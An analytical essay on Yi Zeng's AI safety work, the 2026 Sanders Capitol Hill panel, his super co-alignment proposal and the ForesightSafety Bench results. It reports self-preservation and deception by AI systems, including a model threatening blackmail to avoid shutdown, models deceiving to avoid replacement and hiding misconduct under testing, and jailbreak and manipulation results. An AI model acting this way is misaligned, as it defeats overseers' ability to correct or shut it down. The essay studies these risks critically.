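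The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, followed in October. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Russell, another signatory, denied that this was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The two descriptions differ partly in emphasis, because a prohibition with conditions that nobody can yet meet works as a ban in the meantime.

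Zeng later explained his signature in remarks transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He said there was still no scientific evidence that superintelligence would not bring catastrophe, and no practical way to make it safe enough. He had made a similar case in China in February 2026 to a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. In excerpts published in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he said it was better to slow down and lay a solid foundation for safety, and that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development.

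Zeng and the organisers define superintelligence somewhat differently. The Future of Life Institute defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Zeng told People's Daily that it would surpass people in every respect and be a "life-like entity" with its own consciousness, whereas artificial general intelligence would remain a tool. The institute's prohibition would cover a very capable system without consciousness, but Zeng's understanding of it might not. His narrower definition would also allow his own laboratory's work towards general intelligence.

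### The Beijing institute and its partners

Zeng was meanwhile building organisations in China. Singer and colleagues describe his Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance as a safety institute for the city of Beijing, which has the same administrative rank as a province. The institute appears to test Chinese models for safety, and its products include ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests covering 94 classes of risk.

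Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and several Chinese groups then competed to become China's equivalent. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and that September he showed a slide at the UN about a similar body with a different name. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris. It is a network of existing institutions, with its address and telephone number at Tsinghua, and it presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself when Singer and colleagues studied it.

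Singer and colleagues count Zeng among four notable figures who helped build CnAISDA, with Yao, Fu and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor of public policy. CnAISDA's leaders say it has the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship, and they suspect the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. It has since gained some prominence in China. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that in July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at China's main AI conference, in Shanghai.

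Zeng's third venture was the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net), launched in Beijing on 29 October 2025. He started it with an old collaborator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a lead author of the 2020 paper on cross-cultural cooperation. ANSO, an alliance of science organisations in the countries of China's Belt and Road programme, hosts the network and reported its launch in November (ANSO, 2025). The network is meant to include researchers from poorer countries in particular, but 22 of its 30 expert members work in mainland China or Hong Kong.

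AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), a joint statement by the two chairs, says researchers owe it to society to be neutral, take a long view, warn of risks in good time, advise on policy and help the public understand AI. It is much milder than the IDAIS statements and makes no demands of governments or companies. It also asks researchers to serve as "bridges" to policymaking while staying objective, and Zeng's own career has made it difficult for him to do both.

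### The Capitol Hill panel

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the US Capitol on whether AI could destroy humanity. His guests were Zeng, Xue, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that Zeng and Xue joined online. All four guests agreed that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was not exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%.

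Sanders asked Zeng how AI could escape human control. Zeng replied that people might hand decisions over to it, or might fail to see when and how to intervene, especially as systems became too fast to follow. Xue said that international efforts, including those at the UN, were fragmented and not effective enough. He rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of a US–China race and suggested that the two countries work together on safety standards and technical protocols.

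Near the end, Sanders asked what history could teach about cooperation against an existential threat. Zeng wanted scientists to keep "a very independent role" and to speak from science, "not from the perspective of benefit". He also said that consensus was no longer enough and that the world needed concrete actions that were technically feasible and acceptable to societies. The only one he named was keeping AI away from decisions about nuclear weapons, although the Venice statement contained many others.

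### The critics and the replies

The event drew criticism before it began. A Fox News story, reposted by Political Bytes as *Bernie Sanders plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts* (2026), pointed out that both Chinese guests had ties to government-backed AI bodies. Xue chairs the national governance committee on which Zeng sits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Sanders to rely on American experts, according to Particle.news' *Sanders Draws Fire for Inviting Chinese AI Officials to Capitol Hill*. He also wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. A Washington Post editorial headline called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

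The critics have a serious argument. Sanders had co-sponsored a moratorium on new data centres, which would slow American developers without any matching restraint in China. Advisers to the Chinese government have a reason to welcome that, whatever they believe about extinction. Pekingnology's transcript gives the critics some further support. Before answering the question about history, Zeng returned to an earlier one about children to praise a new rule from ten Chinese ministries. Xue also spoke well of China's regulation, admitting "weaknesses and problems here and there" without specifying them, while Tegmark, an MIT professor, complained that America regulates AI less than sandwiches.

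Western scientists gave their own warnings. Tegmark thought the risk was probably a lot higher than 20%, and Krueger spoke of an "acute crisis". The exchange also went both ways, as Western scientists had presented proposals to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. The Post also wrote that both Chinese academics had argued for guardrails through the UN. Zeng has done so, but in the remarks Pekingnology collected he mentioned the UN only to recall his 2023 briefing.

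The main disagreement is about what the winner of an AI race would gain. Responsible Statecraft, which was sympathetic to the panel, reported that by the panelists' reasoning a race to superintelligence would be suicidal. If nobody can control such a system, it hardly matters who builds it first. Bessent's position makes more sense if the leading country can control its systems, because its lead then gives it power over everyone else's rules. Zeng's claim that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe is directly relevant, and American scientists can assess it without trusting him.

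Official policy soon moved closer to Sanders's position on discussing AI risks with China. On 11 May, in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he welcomed the news that the two governments planned to discuss these risks that week, around the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. He asked them to let leading scientists share technical information and develop red lines. The planned talks weaken the charge that it is naive to discuss AI safety with China at all, but not Bessent's narrower objection, since governments can negotiate without taking advice from each other's advisers.

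There was still no agreement that summer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a meeting at which the American delegate stressed adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, only governments put help with building AI capacity first; most other groups put safety first. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders announced a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently. The statement Zeng had signed, by contrast, would lift the prohibition once its two conditions were met.

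### Whom does he speak for?

Zeng signs statements as an individual, but governments have also been involved in some of his roles. He served on the expert panel of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) also lists a Yi Zeng among its contributors. According to the 2026 report, 29 countries and three international organisations each nominated one member of the panel, but the experts had full control of the content. His Beijing institute is more explicit about its national purpose, describing itself on AIR Net's page as promoting Chinese practice in AI safety and aiming to "amplify China's voice".

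Zeng does more than repeat his government's positions. At Oxford, Beijing and Venice he signed statements demanding registration, outside audits and proof of safety before release. Singer and colleagues found in mid-2025 that China's international engagement had not led to rigorous safety evaluations of its own leading models, so he was asking for more than his government was doing. He also supported a prohibition on superintelligence while Chinese leaders were prioritizing AI as a source of economic growth.

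By the standard he set on Capitol Hill, Zeng is more clearly independent of AI companies than of the state. He told the panel that companies want people to believe their systems truly understand, and said he hoped nobody would build an evil AI to create "a tech empire". He has criticised American technology controls in a speech of his own, but his sharpest demands on China's government are in joint statements that make the same demands of every government.

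## His own proposal: humans and AI shaping values together, 2024–2026

Zeng wrote in June 2023 that a superintelligence might see people as ants, and he repeated the comparison in a March 2024 interview, which MIRI quotes. On Capitol Hill two years later, Sanders read him a fuller version, without knowing its date. In it, Zeng asks why a superintelligence should be kind to people if people cannot be kind to other kinds of life, and he concludes that the biggest bottleneck to coexistence "lies in the humans, not AI". According to Pekingnology's transcript, Zeng replied that he says this in most of his talks.

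Zeng does not think AI's future role in society is fixed. In CGTN's *What lies ahead as we embrace AI?* (2024), he drew a triangle whose corners were AI as a tool, a quasi-member of society and an enemy. In his slides in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he said that most Western countries see AI as a competitor or enemy. He prefers what he calls a symbiotic society, in which people, AI and other species live together.

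In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (April 2025), Zeng, Zhao and fourteen others propose that humans and superintelligent AI shape shared values together, instead of humans imposing theirs on AI. They call this super co-alignment.

### Why he expects present methods to fail

The paper starts from what OpenAI named superalignment, the problem of making AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. It finds three existing approaches insufficient:

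- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This stops working once people can no longer tell which answers are good.
- In scalable oversight, people use AI to help them supervise AI, for example by judging a debate between two models. Zeng and his co-authors object that these methods still depend on human feedback and guidelines, so the system never comes to recognise values for itself.
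- In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. A model at the level of GPT-2 has recovered much of GPT-4's ability in this way. But a stronger model might deceive its supervisor, and a superintelligence might see no reason to remain a pupil.

The first and third objections are serious. The second is too hasty, because the authors classify assistance games as scalable oversight. In an assistance game, an AI system starts out uncertain about what people want and learns this by cooperating with them, which is close to the approach the authors want.

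The three objections show that nobody knows how to instil human values reliably in a superintelligence, but not that people should share the choice of values with AI. The paper's case for co-alignment therefore also depends on the claim that a superintelligence would have an autonomy that one-way alignment cannot accommodate. The paper asserts this claim more than it argues for it.

### Oversight from outside

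One half of the proposal is external oversight. Automated systems would do most of the checking, but people would make the final decision. These systems would test a model's values in many situations, find where they depart from human values and explain why, so that people could correct the relevant part of the training. Safeguards would have several levels for AI at different stages of development, and would change as human values changed.

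An automated checker may be less clever than the system it checks, and the system could deceive it. The paper raises the same objection to weak-to-strong training. Its solution is interpretability, meaning methods for working out what happens inside a model instead of judging it by its behaviour. This would help if it worked well enough, but Tegmark told the Capitol Hill panel that he had decided to leave the field because developers were much closer to building something they could lose control of than to understanding it.

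It is also unclear how final the human decision would be. Zeng and colleagues want the automated system to correct people's "strategic and inductive biases" as well as the model's errors. Such correction could be useful, but a person who relies on a system to correct their judgement is less able to overrule it.

### Morality from within

The other half is what Zeng and his co-authors call intrinsic alignment. They want AI to care about people of its own accord, and they begin with Wang Yangming's teaching on good and evil. An AI system contains neither before training, and human data gives it both. Human feedback is then meant to teach it to tell them apart, but in their view it cannot do so without understanding, which requires thinking, which in turn requires a sense of self.

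For that last step they rely on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", but they reverse his reasoning. He inferred that he existed from the fact that he was thinking, which does not show that a machine needs a sense of self before it can think.

Their argument from biology is better. It follows the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to mammals' care for their young. Evolution gradually extended that care to mates, kin and larger groups. Geoffrey Hinton has a similar idea. He wants developers to build something like a mother's instincts into AI, Zhao (2025) reports in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

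The authors propose to develop morality in AI in roughly the same order. A system would first acquire a sense of self, including an awareness of its body, past experience, abilities and the effects of its actions on others. It would then develop theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, and affective empathy, the ability to share their feelings. Moral intuition would grow out of these, followed by moral reasoning. The authors say developers should start now, while they can still control AI, much as parents teach a child.

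The ant comparison raises a problem for this plan. People have a sense of self, theory of mind and empathy, yet by Zeng's own account they treat other species badly. Human empathy is strongest towards family and friends and usually weak towards creatures as different from us as ants. A superintelligence might find people just as remote. Zeng could answer that engineers, unlike evolution, can aim for a much wider sympathy, but the paper does not explain how they would produce it or check that they had.

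The authors do not claim that these abilities are enough, and they give theory of mind as an example. A system that reads people well can work out what they want from a vague request, but the same skill would help it deceive them, hide its intentions or talk its way out of supervision. The authors cite a study which found that language models can already induce false beliefs in other agents. They therefore want fixed principles and human oversight alongside empathy. Oversight would also settle moral dilemmas in which a system's idea of justice differed from what people wanted.

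The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It cites two earlier studies, one led by Feifei Zhao and the other by Haibo Tong, both co-authors, in which agents used empathy, theory of mind and imagined experience to put others' interests ahead of their own when the two conflicted. It gives no numbers for either study and calls the results an initial demonstration. At most, the results show that researchers can build agents that behave altruistically in dilemmas the researchers have designed. The main question is whether such behaviour would last as a system became far more capable, which no present experiment can answer directly.

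### Values that both sides revise

Zeng and his co-authors see no reason why AI that has reached general intelligence or beyond would keep to conventional human values. They expect it to ask for rights of its own, including privacy, dignity and continued existence. People would then have to revise their values too.

The paper summarises a first draft of the principles, which Zeng had published with two colleagues. Under the draft, humans should respect life, show empathy, respect AI's privacy and adapt their laws. AI should be altruistic, ensure safety, avoid misunderstanding people and accept constraints. Both should respect each other's values, rights and autonomy, and build mutual trust. The paper calls this "a very initial design" for later generations of humans and AI to revise. It also acknowledges that nothing guarantees harmony, and that failure on either side would mean failure overall.

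That last admission makes the plan look fragile. The plan needs both a superintelligence with good intentions and a human population willing to change. Preparing people for a world with other minds makes some sense, but it helps only if the superintelligence is already disposed to negotiate, and ensuring that is the original alignment problem.

### Is AI a mirror?

On the 2026 panel, Zeng explained why he thinks people are the bottleneck. Tegmark had described an experiment in which an AI system learned that an executive was going to shut it down, found evidence of the executive's affair in company emails and threatened to expose him. Zeng replied that such behaviour is "not really from AI". He said his institute had identified 94 classes of AI safety threat and found a counterpart in human society for every one. He concluded that AI is a mirror that shows people their own dark side, and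 predicted that it could come to use every kind of human misbehaviour.

The 94 classes come from *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), on which Zeng is one of two corresponding authors. The researchers tested 22 language models, though not all of them on every test. Some questions came from existing datasets. For others, researchers wrote examples, a strong model produced variations and people screened the results. In most tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each response was unsafe. The researchers also tried five jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

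| Test | Lowest share of unsafe responses | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, asked for directly | 0% (three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5) | 11.7% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) |
| Harmful content, with jailbreaks | 0.07% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 45.3% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) |
| Dangerous instructions to a robot | 9.0% (GPT-5.2) | 69.4% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Deception, manipulation and flattery | 22.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 65.7% (GLM-4.7) |
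| Catastrophic and existential risks | 12.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 67.5% (Doubao-Seed-1.8) |

These results suggest that a model's safety in one area is weak evidence of its safety in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best in four of these tests and worst with robots. GPT-5.2 did best with robots, but it failed every test of whether a model obeys a human order to stop, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed only 2%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was usually less safe than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that better reasoning can reduce safety, though it comes from only one pair of models.

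These scores should be treated with some caution. GPT-4o was both a judge and one of the models tested. The social tests used about 20 new cases for each risk, so a single response could change a score by five percentage points. The group's own tests of catastrophic risk asked about imagined scenarios, so they measure only what a model says it would do. The score for "scalable oversight" comes from very hard science questions, which mostly measure whether a model knows the answers. Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones.

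The benchmark does not establish Zeng's claim that AI mirrors human wrongdoing. Its categories sort risks by type and setting, such as robotics, science or finance, and its tests measure how often a model responds unsafely, not where it learned to do so. Many of the risks have obvious human counterparts, including fraud, bullying, bluffing and pollution. Others fit the comparison badly. An AI system that copies itself onto other computers is doing something no human can do, and a robot that misjudges an unlabelled chemical is not imitating human wrongdoing.

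Tegmark had offered a different explanation for the blackmail. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, predicted almost twenty years ago that a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any goal would resist being shut down, because a shutdown would stop it from achieving that goal. A model might then learn how to blackmail someone from human writing, but its reason for doing so would come from having a goal. Cleaner data and kinder people would remove much of the danger if Zeng is right, but if Omohundro is right, even a system trained only on writing by good people might still resist. The experiment Tegmark described cannot show which explanation is correct, because the model had both a goal and human training data.

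Zeng's weaker claim is still reasonable. In People's Daily's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), the full version of the interview that appeared in English a month later, he said that the internet records a great deal of bad human behaviour and that a superintelligence would inevitably learn from it. That would make alignment harder.

### Gödel, Turing and completely safe AI

Zeng also told the panel that nobody may be able to create a completely safe AI, and he called this a scientific fact. In the 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to find complete and provably consistent axioms for all of mathematics, and a mechanical method for deciding whether any statement was provable. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable, and cannot prove its own consistency.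 Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. From these results, Zeng inferred that a mathematical proof of complete safety "may not apply" to AI.

The conclusion does not follow as he stated it. Turing's result rules out a universal checker that correctly judges the safety of every possible program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program written to count down from ten and then halt will do so. Engineers can also design systems so that a safety proof is possible, and run only those for which they find one. They would reject some harmless programs, but they would not need to decide every case. Tegmark and Omohundro have argued for building advanced AI this way. Gödel's theorem does not rule out this approach either. It shows that some statements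 have no proof in a given formal system, but the safety of a carefully designed program need not be one of them.

Zeng's conclusion may well be right for other reasons. A proof covers only what the engineers have written down. They can prove that a program never sends a certain command, but "never harms anyone" has no agreed mathematical definition. A proof about a machine's effects in the world also depends on assumptions about that world. Current AI makes this harder because developers produce large models through training and do not understand most of what results. These are limits of specification and engineering, and research might reduce them.

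Zeng said "maybe" more than once when making this argument, and he still wanted developers to maximise safety before going further. The Beijing statement he signed in 2024 had also accepted mathematical proof as one way for a developer to show that a system will not cross a red line. He did not say how much safety would be enough, which matters a great deal if complete safety is impossible.

### The disagreement with David Krueger

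On the panel, Krueger and Zeng both based arguments on how people treat animals. Krueger pointed to the species that people have driven extinct, usually by taking their habitat for some project. He thought that once superintelligence existed, people would struggle to keep any power over the future, and eventually to get the basic resources they need to survive. He considered this the most likely outcome with present technology and put the risk above 50% if nobody acts.

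Zeng "respectfully" disagreed. He said that the history of other species shows what people are like now, but that people can become more humane. If they learned more empathy for animals, he argued, they would have a chance to teach AI to be "super altruistic", with compassion for a species less powerful than itself.

Zeng and Krueger disagree about what would determine a superintelligence's behaviour. Zeng thinks it is largely the example that people set. Krueger argues that a system with the wrong goal could take what people need without imitating anyone or bearing any ill will. Human kindness to animals would prevent this only if it somehow entered the system's goals, and Krueger said that researchers do not know how to give AI the goals they intend. Krueger has the better argument on this point, because Zeng's hope depends on solving that problem.

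Timing is another problem for Zeng's proposal. Krueger guessed that superintelligence might take about five years and said he would be surprised if it took twenty. Moral change on the scale Zeng has in mind has usually taken generations, and the old books and websites would remain in the training data. Zeng could reply that this is why he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence for now.

The ant comparison suggests that even a well-meaning superintelligence might not know how to help people. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what humans aligned with ants would be like, and finds no completely satisfactory answer. Helping ants, rather than just leaving them alone, requires some idea of what a good life for an ant would be. An altruistic superintelligence would need a similar idea about people, and empathy alone might not provide it.

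Krueger softened his view after Zeng spoke. He said the future was not fixed and could be very good with AI, although he still thought things would probably go wrong on the present course. Both men wanted more time. They differed mainly over whether to use it only for controlling AI or also for improving people.

### Would self-awareness make AI harder to control?

Zeng proposes giving AI a sense of self so that it will care about others. But a system that knows what it is and what it can do may be better at resisting its supervisors. He mentioned evidence for this in People's Daily, citing research in which language models deceived people to avoid replacement and hid misconduct when they recognised that they were being tested. He also said that a conscious superintelligence would be harder to control.

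Other Chinese scientists have worried about the same thing. A 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun, of Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and six others lists the "uncontrollability of consciousness" among the risks of general AI, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* The paper's use of "consciousness" is loose and seems to include a system's awareness of its situation and its ability to scheme. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University has speculated that fully aligning language models with people would require self-awareness, which partly supports Zeng. But Zhang thinks this is unnecessary, because machine intelligence need not resemble human intelligence.

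Zeng replies that superintelligence may develop self-awareness anyway. In China Daily's excerpts, he says that the ideal is therefore for AI to form "moral intuition, empathy and altruism on its own" instead of relying only on rules from outside. Shaping self-awareness early, while people can still correct mistakes, is sensible if it is unavoidable, but building it on purpose adds an unnecessary danger if it is not. On the panel, Tegmark proposed the alternative of building narrow, controllable AI that can cure diseases without replacing people. The super co-alignment paper mostly assumes that AI will advance towards superintelligence and does not compare its plan with Tegmark's.

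A self-aware system might also have a claim against being switched off. The paper predicts that advanced AI will demand a right to exist, and calls for humans and AI to respect each other's rights. Yet the Oxford statement that Zeng signed calls for the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line. A society could hold both positions, as some societies recognise a right to life but allow killing in self-defence. It would have to settle the exceptions in advance, because a superintelligence could argue very persuasively against its own shutdown.

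### Shared values and fixed red lines

The paper calls for external oversight to provide "inviolable red lines" and for AI to "automatically reconstruct safety boundaries" through its own reasoning as values change. In People's Daily, Zeng compared safety to a gene that nobody can delete. It is hard to see how a boundary can be inviolable if the AI it constrains helps to redraw it.

One possible answer, not spelled out in the paper, is that people could keep a short list of prohibitions, such as never helping to build biological weapons, under human control alone, and negotiate with AI about everything else. Many constitutions similarly protect a few provisions from amendment and leave the rest to ordinary politics. This division would fit the paper's requirement that humans make the final decision. It fits less well with the claim that a superintelligence would improve on "the current human-centric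 value system", since that system includes people's reasons for the red lines.

People sometimes revise their morals for good reasons, and an intelligent AI partner might help them do so, but it might also persuade them to adopt whatever values suit it. ForesightSafety Bench lists manipulation and the loss of human agency among its risks, and 15 of the 22 models it tested used psychological manipulation in every scenario designed to draw it out. Zeng's proposal gives no test for whether a society has learned from a superintelligence or given in to it, and the people judging this would be the ones whose values had changed.
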